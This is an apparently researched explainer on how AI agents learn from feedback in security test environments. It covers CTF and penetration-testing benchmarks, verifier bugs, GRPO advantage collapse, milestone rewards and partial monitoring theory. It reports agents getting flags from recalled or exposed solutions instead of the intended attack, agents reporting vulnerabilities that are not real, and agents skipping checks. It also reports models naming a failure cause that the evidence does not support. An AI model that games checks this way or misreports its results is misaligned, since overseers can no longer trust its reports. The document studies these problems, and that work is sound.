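# Learning from environments that hide or disguise results, and turning execution logs into failure diagnoses

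## How agents learn from what an environment tells them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, by issuing commands or calling tools. It can improve by trial and error, with the agent or its developers using the environment's response to each attempt to decide what to change before the next. How well this works depends heavily on the response. A program that fails its tests usually produces an error message with a line number. A well-defended computer system may not respond to a failed attempt at all, or it may return the same generic error for every kind of mistake, or false information that its owner planted. These results give little information about what to change and may be misleading. Much of the research on this problem comes from computer security, where agents attack deliberately vulnerable test systems with the owner's permission.

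### One attempt at a test server

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the address of a test server and asks it to retrieve a secret string from it. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and issues a command. A program runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The server has cut the connection, so the result reads "connection reset". The model tries something else and gets "connection reset" again. This loop repeats until the agent submits the right string or runs out of steps. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a security agent that runs on this loop, with one short rationale and one shell command per turn.

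The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the prompts, tools, memory and loop. A rollout is one complete attempt, and its trace is the log of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether the rollout succeeded. For the test server, it could be a few lines of code that compare two strings.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms "trial", "transcript", "grader" and "harness" for roughly the same things. It also separates what an agent claims from what happened. A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

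### Two channels

The agent at the test server gets two kinds of feedback. After each command, it gets an observation from the target, through whatever defences the target's owner has set up. At the end, it gets an outcome signal, usually just success or failure, from a verifier that the test's designers wrote.

This explains how two seemingly conflicting claims in *CyberEvolver* can both be true. Fan and colleagues argue that security suits self-improving agents because its tasks have "clean programmatic verifiers", and a few paragraphs later they write that security environments "deliberately obscure feedback". The first claim is about the outcome signal, and the second is about the observations. If ten rollouts against the test server fail, the verifier correctly marks all ten as failures, and the agent sees a long list of "connection reset" lines that may look identical whether it was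 close to a solution or nowhere near one.

The verdict is reliable because the designers of a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge hide a secret string, the flag, where a solver should be able to reach it only by exploiting a weakness. Penetration-testing benchmarks imitate a professional security test, from finding the services on a network to breaking into a machine, and many also end in a flag. *AutoPenBench* (2024) contains 33 such tasks and splits each into milestones so that researchers can measure partial progress.

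*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates how an application handles requests from what the agent reads in reply. The experiment placed a relay between the agents and a vulnerable web application. The application processed every request as usual, but in half of the 450 runs the relay altered selected replies before the agent read them. The vulnerability was always present, so the correct verdict stayed the same even when the agent's evidence changed.

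Even inside a benchmark, the results are not always clean, because verifiers have bugs. For some tasks in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real web vulnerabilities, the grader counted any change in the target's state as a success. Fan and colleagues found that it could record the starting state before the target, a WordPress site, had finished setting up its database. The grader could then count WordPress's own setup changes as a successful attack, so they had to fix the timing before they could trust the scores.

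A correct flag reliably shows that an agent submitted the right string, but it is weaker evidence that the agent did what the designers wanted to test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) examines the traces of 1,435 CTF attempts by six models. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the recovered flags came from an attack documented in the trace. Of the remaining flags, 127 appeared only in an agent's reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that the agent had legitimately worked out 115 of these. Agents recalled others from published solutions or read them where they were exposed.

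Outside a benchmark, there may be no final check. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents and ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The network had no hidden flags to find, so the researchers and the university's IT staff had to decide which reported vulnerabilities were real. Among the agents that reported anything, between 55% and 82% of the findings were real, while eight of the ten professionals reported only real ones. At those rates, an agent that learned from its own belief that it had succeeded would have learned from a fair number of false successes.

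The strongest models have also outgrown many of these benchmarks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code took less than an hour to solve each of the CTF challenges that had defeated most human participants in an earlier study, even with AI assistance. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company that had dismissed the public benchmarks as "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Saturation is a serious problem for measuring how dangerous a new model is, but it matters less for studying feedback, which mainly requires tasks with known results that can be rerun under the same conditions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces tests on real systems, still calls controlled benchmarks essential for much the same reason.

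### Where the learning happens

The simplest response to failure is to try again without changing anything. Researchers measure how well this works with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen.

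Fan and colleagues saw almost no such growth. They ran their starting agent sixteen times on every target, and its average success rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points between pass@4 and pass@16. The agent probably had close to zero chance of success on most of the targets it had failed four times, so more attempts would have helped very little unless something in the agent changed.

That change can go in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or in the scaffold, which *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fixed, non-weight part of an agent. A change to the scaffold might be a new line in the prompt, a better tool, or a note in memory about the last attempt. It takes effect on the next rollout and people can read it, but it can only redirect abilities that the model already has. A weight update can alter those abilities, but it takes far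 more computation, and an update that helps on one task can hurt on another.

The same model can perform very differently depending on its scaffold. In the university test, GPT-5 outperformed half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, the scaffold that Lin and colleagues had built. It outperformed two of them in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and none in a third scaffold, CyAgent. But on Cybench, a standard set of CTF challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. The choice between working scaffolds therefore seems to matter most on long, messy tasks. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), turning a bare model into an agent by giving it a scaffold raises benchmark scores more than moving to the next model generation does.

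*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between learning in the scaffold and learning in the weights. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks. Each stream involved repairing one code library, using one suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, or fixing queries to one database. The agent attempted each new task sixteen times and could learn from those attempts only after the researchers had scored them. For scaffold learning, they replayed the logs of earlier attempts in the model's context, which is the text it reads before it acts. For weight learning, they used reinforcement learning with GRPO, the group-based method described below.

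| What the agent could change | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only (GRPO) | 37.0% |
| Context only (best policy) | 49.4% |
| Context and weights | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. The further gain from adding GRPO is small relative to standard errors of a point or more, though GRPO also improved the average under the three other memory policies that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried. Agents that could reread old logs looked fewer things up and finished sooner, but on the database tasks they increasingly submitted an answer without running any query first. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking.

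These percentages are not a reliable guide to results on a defended server, because all four environments gave fairly informative replies. The best memory policy also stored only successful attempts, so its memory would stay empty against a target that no rollout has beaten.

### How a group of rollouts changes the weights

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a way to train language models on mathematics. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model. Earlier methods often trained a second network to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps:

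1. Sample G rollouts of the same task from the current model.
2. Score each one, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Turn each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group.
4. Adjust the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The advantage of rollout i is

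$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is that rollout's reward, r̄ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The core of the weight update is then

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability the model assigns to rollout y_i on task x. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The advantage determines whether the update moves them in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

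If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65, and if four succeed, each gets +1. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results, a bias described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This may be welcome on a hard task, provided the one success is genuine. Mirtaheri and colleagues left the division out.

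Training an agent means scoring a whole rollout of many steps. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on capture-the-flag challenges. A captured flag earned 1 point, each valid command that ran earned 0.1, and each malformed or failed command subtracted 0.1. They added up the points, computed one advantage per rollout and applied it to every word the agent produced. They excluded the environment's replies from the update because the model did not write them.

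Weight training and scaffold editing depend differently on observations and the outcome signal. In plain GRPO with a success-or-failure reward, observations influence what the agent does next, but only the outcome signal determines which rollouts are reinforced. Because one reward covers the whole attempt, training discourages a sensible step in a failed rollout as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Editing a scaffold requires knowing more than that the attempt failed. The improving agent in *SIA* reads the full trace of every attempt, and *CyberEvolver* first condenses the trace into a written diagnosis. A faulty verifier therefore harms weight training most directly, while unhelpful or false observations most directly harm scaffold editing.

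### Four ways feedback can fail

Sparse or wrong feedback is mainly a problem with the outcome signal, while hidden or deceptive feedback is mainly a problem with the observations. An environment can have several of these problems at once.

- Sparse feedback is correct but rarely distinguishes one attempt from another. A learner driver takes the test ten times and each time gets a slip of paper with the word "fail" on it.
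- Hidden feedback is the same for different underlying causes. A caller reaches voicemail and cannot tell whether the friend is asleep, out of range or annoyed.
- Wrong feedback is a verdict that sometimes contradicts the true result, at random or systematically. A tired teacher now and then marks a right answer wrong, and a teacher with a misprinted answer key does so for every pupil who gets question seven right.
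- Deceptive feedback is false feedback that an opponent chooses in order to steer the agent. A poker player with a winning hand sighs and hesitates so that the others will keep betting.

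## Sparse feedback: what a bare failure leaves out

Suppose the agent at the test server has a 1% chance of retrieving the secret string on each attempt, and the verifier never makes a mistake. Anyone who knew these odds would be 99% confident that the first attempt would fail, so a failure verdict gives them almost no new information.

Information theory measures the addition in bits. An outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so this failure carries 0.014 bits and a success would have carried 6.6. The average for one attempt with success probability p is

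$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which comes to about 0.08 bits at p = 1% and one full bit at p = 50%. The agent would need about twelve attempts at this server to gain as much information as it gets from one attempt at a task it solves half the time.

### When every rollout in a group fails

Rare success causes a further problem for GRPO, because a group of G rollouts that all fail has only zero advantages and leaves the weights unchanged. The same thing happens if all G succeed. Researchers call this advantage collapse or gradient starvation. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability that it happens to a group as

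$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, the second term is 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92 and the first is negligible. About 92% of groups contribute nothing, and an informative one turns up roughly once per hundred rollouts. For other success rates and group sizes, the formula gives these shares of uninformative groups:

| Success rate per rollout | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
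| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups help a lot at a 10% or 25% success rate but very little at 1%. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate that most groups of eight become uninformative once the success rate drops below 8.3%.

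A model's average success rate can make the problem look milder than it is. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each task, 32% of its groups of four attempts are uninformative. If it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is the same, but every group is uninformative. Real training sets fall somewhere in between. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four from one training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a model that started at a success rate of about 25%. Of these groups, 69% were uninformative, with every attempt failing in 55% and every attempt succeeding in 14.5%.

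### How much training it costs

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of uninformative groups while training six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 28% to 45% were uninformative, depending on the model. They chose problems of intermediate difficulty because easy and hard problems produce uninformative groups more often, so the share is probably higher on a typical hard task.

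Across 245 training setups that also varied model size, problem difficulty and group size, the share of uninformative groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That share is a useful early warning, but it does not show that collapse caused all the bad results. A weak model on hard problems will have more all-fail groups, and it will also score lower simply because the model is weak and the problems are hard.

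A model can drift into this region during training. Aphale and Liu gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through a set of worked solutions before starting GRPO. More passes raised its initial success rate from 15.1% to 18.7% but made its answers less varied, and the version with the highest initial score did worst under GRPO. In one run, that version's success rate was 8.5% after 50 steps and 2.0% after 200. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight are uninformative. Starvation better explains why the model got stuck there than why it fell, since a zero gradient leaves the weights unchanged. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a success rate between 35% and 41%, did not collapse.

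### Changing what each rollout is compared with

Nie and colleagues tried a very simple fix. They replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that the advantage is

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1$$

A success always gets +1 and a failure always gets −1, whatever happened in the rest of the group. An all-fail group now changes the weights, even though it contains no success to imitate. The probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to one, so making the sampled failures less likely makes other rollouts more likely, and some of those are correct. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, the push from all-fail groups is

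$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

which is the direction that raises the success rate, and therefore pass@k as well.

Over 200 steps of training on GSM8K with groups of four, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 25.5% to only 28.4% with the standard group-relative advantage, but to 73.8% with the fixed reference. Each method was run with seven random seeds, and the worst run with the fixed reference (64.6%) scored far higher than the best run without it (30.6%).

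There are several reasons not to expect such a large gap elsewhere. With groups of eight, the standard method reached 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%, so doubling the group size recovered most of what the standard method had lost, though the larger groups also used twice as many rollouts per task and slightly different settings. The 25.5% score also understates the untrained model's ability. It scored 81.4% on a sample of 200 questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer. Training had capped answers at 256 tokens, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit and put the answer in the expected format. On the more generous test, the fixed reference scored 93.2% and the standard method 85.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the fixed reference did slightly worse than the standard method with groups of eight (29.3%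 against 32.3%), although its three runs varied widely.

What happens when no attempt ever succeeds? The gradient in the formula above can be rewritten as

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \text{ correct}\right]$$

The expectation is the average direction that would make correct rollouts more likely, and the average update is only p times that direction. At a 1% success rate, the average update is a weak push in the right direction. At one in a billion it is practically nothing, and at zero it is exactly zero. Individual updates still move the weights then, because each failure has an advantage of −1, but they only shift probability among wrong rollouts. The proof assumes a success rate above zero for this reason. In the same study, the weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did not improve at all. Nie and colleagues attribute this to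 the model having almost no chance of solving most of the problems.

Other repairs have the same limit. A method by He and colleagues adds made-up rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. If four small positive values are added to a group of eight failures, each real failure gets the same advantage, about −0.62. The method raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over plain GRPO. Their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.0% to 74.1%. On GSM8K, however, both trained versions scored well below the untrained model's 86.3%, so some of the benefit may have been less damage from training.

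All eight failures still get the same number. The made-up rewards contain no information about the task, so a near miss is pushed down as much as a hopeless attempt.

Running more rollouts can provide new information. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with eight rollouts per task, then gives tasks with no success two more at a time until a rollout succeeds or the shared budget runs out. For groups that remain uninformative, it replaces the observed success rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of successes in n rollouts, so eight failures count as a 10% success rate and the advantages are no longer zero. Combined with discarding surplus rollouts before the weight update, the method cut total training compute by about 48% without reducing accuracy. But a task with a 1% success rate needs a hundred attempts on average to produce one success, and extra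 attempts at an impossible task never produce one.

### A search that could not rank its own candidates

Sparse feedback also causes trouble when the weights stay fixed and only the scaffold changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a method for improving coding agents in which a model rewrites the agent's code. HGM tests each new variant on a few tasks, and the more promising variants get more tests and more descendants. Fan and colleagues adapted it to CVE-Bench as a comparison for CyberEvolver. They used the model Kimi-K2.5 in every role and the "zero-day" version of the benchmark, which doesn't describe the vulnerability to the agent.

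The search had a budget of 640 rollouts across 40 targets. It generated 69 variants, ten of which contained no real change, and tested 47. Together they solved only 10 of the 40 targets. Six targets were solved within the first 20 rollouts and the last by rollout 523, so the final 117 rollouts solved no new targets.

HGM allocates its tests by Thompson sampling. For each variant, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the variant's record so far, then favours the variant with the highest draw. This works well if the records gradually separate good variants from bad ones. Here, the median variant had been tested on just 11 tasks. Sixteen variants had scored zero, and the best had solved 6 of 27, or 22.2%. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, the standard error of that best score is

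$$\sqrt{\frac{0.222 \times 0.778}{27}} \approx 0.080$$

or 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 11% to 41%. The original, unmodified agent succeeded on 18.3% of single attempts, comfortably inside that range. Given 27 tasks, it would solve six or more about 37% of the time. With 47 noisy scores to choose from, the highest was likely to owe something to luck.

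The low scores were no more reliable. For a variant tested on 11 tasks, one extra success adds 9 percentage points to the score. A variant exactly as good as the original would score zero on 11 tasks about 11% of the time, and more often on fewer tasks, so some of the sixteen variants that scored zero may have been just as good as the original.

Variants also had very little room to stand out from the original agent. If the 30 unsolved targets really were out of reach, a perfect variant that always solved the other ten would average 25% on randomly chosen targets, less than 7 points above the original agent. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the best-tested variant. To distinguish a 22.2% agent from an 18.3% agent at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the search would have needed about 1,600 rollouts of each, but it had only 640 in total.

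Fan and colleagues' fuller test of the selected variant is consistent with this. The variant solved 20.0% of the targets within four attempts, compared with 19.8% for the original agent.

The search was also poor at selecting what to change. Fifty of the 69 variants added or edited tools, mostly wrappers around programs that the agent could already run from its command line. The wrappers hard-coded options that the agent could previously choose, and when a wrapper failed, the agent could no longer see the exact command behind it. Only 14 variants changed the agent's main loop or supporting code. The search tested two of these, and they solved 2 of their 28 tasks.

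Fan and colleagues blame the bare verdict for this, since a failure does not show which part of the agent to fix. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot separate this cause from others. They ran one search with one model, kept prompts written for coding tasks, and cut the limit from 1,000 model calls per task to 30. HGM also uses a model to diagnose failures, so the search did not rely on verdicts alone. The ranking problem is more certain, because it follows from the number of tests and would affect any method that relied on the same scores.

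### Training only on successful rollouts

When successes are rare, a common response is to collect them and train the model to imitate them. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 658 capture-the-flag challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. Two models together made up to twelve attempts at each challenge and produced 1,006 successful rollouts. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two rollouts per challenge so that easy challenges wouldn't dominate, which left 486 rollouts from 274 challenges. Training Qwen3-32B on these raised its average success rate on three benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%.

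That is a large improvement from a small amount of data, but the method discards most of the agents' attempts. If every challenge received all twelve attempts, about 6,900 of the 7,900 rollouts were failures, and none of them entered the training set. The 384 challenges that no rollout solved therefore contributed nothing. In GRPO's terms, a success gets an advantage of 1 and a failure gets 0, so the model learns something from all-success groups but still learns nothing from all-fail groups. Many of the solved challenges had just one success in twelve attempts.

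Keeping a whole successful rollout also means copying its detours and lucky guesses. The audit by Milner and colleagues showed that some captured flags do not come from the attack the challenge was meant to test.

To get more successes, Zhuo and colleagues added published solutions to the prompt where they could find a match. This raised the average number of solved challenges across six models from 168 to 217. They removed the solutions from the logs before training and manually checked a fifth of the logs for leftover text. Even when no solution text remains, the agent in an edited log may choose the right approach before it has seen any evidence for it, and a model that imitates such a log could learn to commit to an approach too early.

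### Rewarding commands that run

In Pentest-R1, Kong and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for capturing the flag, subtracted 0.2 if the rollout ended with a wrong flag, and applied the rewards and penalties of 0.1 per command described above. Training used four rollouts per task, with eight turns in each. If the agent succeeded 1% of the time and only the flag earned a reward, 96% of these groups of four would be uninformative because every rollout would fail and get the same score. With the smaller rewards and penalties, two failed rollouts usually get different scores, so the agent can learn before it captures its first flag.

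The difference may have little to do with progress, though. An agent that lists a directory eight times earns 0.8, more than the 0.7 earned by an agent that makes three failed attempts and captures the flag on its fourth turn. The reward also favours slow solutions, since seven harmless commands followed by the flag earn 1.7, while capturing it immediately earns 1.0.

GRPO can magnify these small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four rollouts miss the flag. Three run eight valid commands each and earn 0.8, and the fourth makes one typing mistake and earns 0.6. Under the standard formula, the first three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. That is as large in magnitude as the advantage a successful rollout gets when two of eight succeed. The rollout with the typo may also have been the only one close to a solution.

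A failed command can also be useful, because its error message sometimes rules out a theory or reveals which software is running. This reward discourages the agent from trying commands that might fail.

We can't tell from Kong and colleagues' results whether these small rewards helped, because the team compared versions with and without each stage of training, but none rewarded for the flag alone. The starting model solved one of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench (3.0%). Training in the live environment raised this to 9.1%, or to 24.2% when the model first trained on expert walkthroughs.

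### Rewarding milestones

Reaching a milestone is closer to what the designers want than running a command without errors. *AutoPenBench* defines generic and task-specific milestones, such as finding the right service or gaining access to the machine. A developer could base rewards on these milestones, so that a rollout that reached the fourth would score higher than one that stopped at the second.

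Kong and colleagues report both milestones and full solutions, and the two measures are only loosely related. Their complete training process raised the share of tasks solved from 3.0% to 24.2%, but the share of milestones completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, completed more milestones than the trained model (37.9%) but solved half as many tasks (12.1%). An agent rewarded for milestones could therefore keep collecting reward from the early stages, which usually involve scanning and gathering information, without getting better at the step that decides the task.

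Claude 4 Opus showed the opposite pattern, solving 18.2% of tasks but completing only 16.4% of milestones. Kong and colleagues point out that agents sometimes find a valid route that the benchmark's designers did not expect, which may partly explain this result. Milestone rewards would give such an agent little credit along the way and could push it back towards the expected route.

Writing good milestones also requires knowing a solution in advance. Benchmark designers have one, but someone testing an unfamiliar system usually does not.

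## Hidden feedback: different causes that look the same

Milestones show how far an agent got, but not why it stopped. Suppose the agent at the test server sends a request and gets no response. A filter may have dropped the request because of something in the input, or the request may never have reached the application, and the agent can't tell which from the lack of response. It should change the input in the first case, but that won't help in the second.

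Feedback is hidden when two states of the world call for different actions but return the same observation. If o(s, a) is what the agent observes after taking action a in state s, then states s₁ and s₂ look the same under a set of actions when

$$o(s_1, a) = o(s_2, a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ in the set}$$

Whether two causes look the same depends on which actions are considered. They may look identical under every action the agent has tried so far but different under one it hasn't tried yet.

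An error message can hide the cause of a failure as much as no message at all. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that guesses two airport codes, reads that no route is available between them, and concludes that there is no such flight.

### Partial observability

Reinforcement-learning researchers call settings like this partially observable. Their standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), has a hidden state and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Since the agent can't see the state, it has to work with a belief, which is a probability for each state it considers possible. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

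$$P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{filtered})\,P(\text{filtered})}{P(\text{silence})}$$

If both causes always produce silence, observing silence doesn't change how likely either one is. An agent that starts out 60% confident that the filter is the cause is still 60% confident after a hundred attempts with no reply.

Partly hidden feedback is much less of a problem. Suppose a failed connection produces an error message one time in five, independently each time, and a filter never produces one. If the agent starts out 60% confident that a filter is the cause, one attempt without an error message raises its confidence to 65%, and ten such attempts raise it to 93%.

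### When the learner never sees its losses

Partial monitoring is a simpler model that separates an action's loss from what the learner sees. The learner knows two tables in advance. The loss matrix gives the loss for each action under each possible outcome, and the feedback matrix gives the signal the learner receives. In every round, an opponent picks an outcome, the learner picks an action, and the learner sees only the signal. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the example of "apple tasting". A seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but can't sell it afterwards. If the seller sells it untasted, it may be rotten, and the seller never finds out whether it was.

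The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(a_t, x_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(a, x_t)$$

Here a_t is the learner's action in round t and x_t is the outcome. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner's average shortfall per round stays the same however long it plays. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, call the game learnable in this second case.

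*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed about a decade of work by several groups on how fast regret has to grow. Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The growth rates below are for the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence of outcomes, and the last two columns omit constants and logarithmic factors.

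| Class | Condition | Regret grows as | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | T^(1/2) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two conditions concern pairs of actions that tie as the best choice under some mix of outcomes. To choose between the two actions in a pair, the learner needs to know the difference between their losses. In a locally observable game, it can estimate that difference by playing only those two actions, or others that are just as good whenever the two tie for best, so it learns while playing actions that may well be right. In a globally observable game, it can still estimate the difference but may have to play much worse actions to do so. If no combination of actions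 reveals the difference for some pair, the game is hopeless.

### Two repairs and a probe

The silent server example can be treated as a small game of this kind. In each round, the cause of the silence is either "filtered" or "never arrived", and the agent chooses a repair. Its loss is 0 if the repair is right and 1 if it is wrong. The agent gets no response even after the right repair, which can happen when a second obstacle further along also causes silence.

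| Action | Loss if filtered | Loss if never arrived | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the input | 0 | 1 | Silence |
| Fix the connection | 1 | 0 | Silence |
| Probe | 1 | 1 | The true cause |

Without a probe, the agent sees the same silence whether the filter is always the cause or the request never arrives, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it changes the input in a share q of the T rounds, it loses (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, while always using the right repair would lose nothing. The worst-case regret over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 500, which an agent can achieve by tossing a coin to choose the repair.

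Adding the probe makes the game learnable, but learning is expensive. The probe uses up a whole round, so it costs as much as a wrong repair. The agent could probe in m randomly chosen rounds, which costs about m and gives an estimate of how often the filter is to blame, accurate to roughly 1/√m. Choosing one repair on the strength of that estimate can then cost about T/√m over the remaining rounds. The total,

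$$m + \frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}$$

is of order T^(2/3) when m is about T^(2/3), and no other choice of m improves on that order. With 1,000 rounds, the agent would probe about 100 times and could lose about another 100 through errors in the estimate.

How fast regret grows depends on the loss from probing. Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse the same game as a spam filter that can answer "don't know", incur a loss of c, and then learn the true label. Regret grows as T^(2/3) when c is above 1/2, and as T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors, when c is above zero and at most 1/2. When the two causes are equally likely, a blind guess incurs an average loss of 1/2, so a probe with c at or below 1/2 loses no more than guessing and also provides information. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) call a version with c = 1/4 "costly matching pennies" in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*. In that version,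 replacing some of the guesses with probes both reduces the loss and provides more information.

A probe with a high penalty is also easy to overlook. If the penalty is above 1/2, the probe is never the best action in any state, so Thompson sampling, which HGM used to allocate its tests, never chooses it. Kirschner and colleagues note that Thompson sampling and "optimism", another common approach to exploration, both fail in some partial monitoring games. An agent whose prompt tells it to try the most promising fix will tend to overlook the probe for much the same reason.

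The theory assumes that the cause can change every round, which is too pessimistic for a real agent. If the cause stays the same, one truthful probe is enough to identify it, and that takes a single round. But the theory is also too generous, because it gives the learner both tables, including a complete list of possible causes and what each would look like. An agent working with an unfamiliar server has no such list.

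### The limit on any diagnosis

Could a careful reader of the trace do better? Developers often have a model read the trace of a failed rollout and write a diagnosis, a structured report of what failed, where, why and on what evidence. The argument that this can't always work has three premises:

1. The diagnoser computes its report from the trace and its prior knowledge, perhaps with some randomness. Prior knowledge here means the model's weights, its prompt and any documents it can read.
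2. The prior knowledge contains nothing about which cause was at work in this particular rollout, although it may include how common each cause is.
3. Both causes would have produced the same trace.

It follows that the diagnoser would have written the same report whichever cause was at work, apart from random variation. In information theory this is a case of the data processing inequality. If Z is the cause, X the trace and D the diagnosis, with the prior knowledge held fixed, then

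$$I(Z; D \mid X) = 0$$

so once the trace is known, the diagnosis contains no further information about the cause. Longer reasoning doesn't help, because the reasoning also comes from X.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) analyzes this problem in school algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. A tutor who sees only the answer can do no better than pick the most common explanation. If that explanation accounts for 70% of such answers, the tutor will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Xu and Yu prove this limit mathematically but have not yet tested their method on pupils.

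A diagnoser at this limit should report that the evidence does not settle the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five models would. Zhu and Pu generated logs of a workflow that updates a record. In the faulty logs, one component picks a reference to the wrong record, the system acts on it several steps later, and a final check fails. They made matched pairs in which the wrong reference enters at different steps, then hid parts of the logs until the two logs in each pair were identical. The prompt told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" if the log did not support a single origin. A second prompt also told them to rule out the alternatives before answering.

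| Model | Named one origin anyway | With the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These results come from pairs that kept as much of the log as possible. When Zhu and Pu hid much more, no model named an origin. The models seem to have treated a detailed log as evidence, even though the details could not distinguish the two causes. The second prompt also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%.

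### How much more the trace contains

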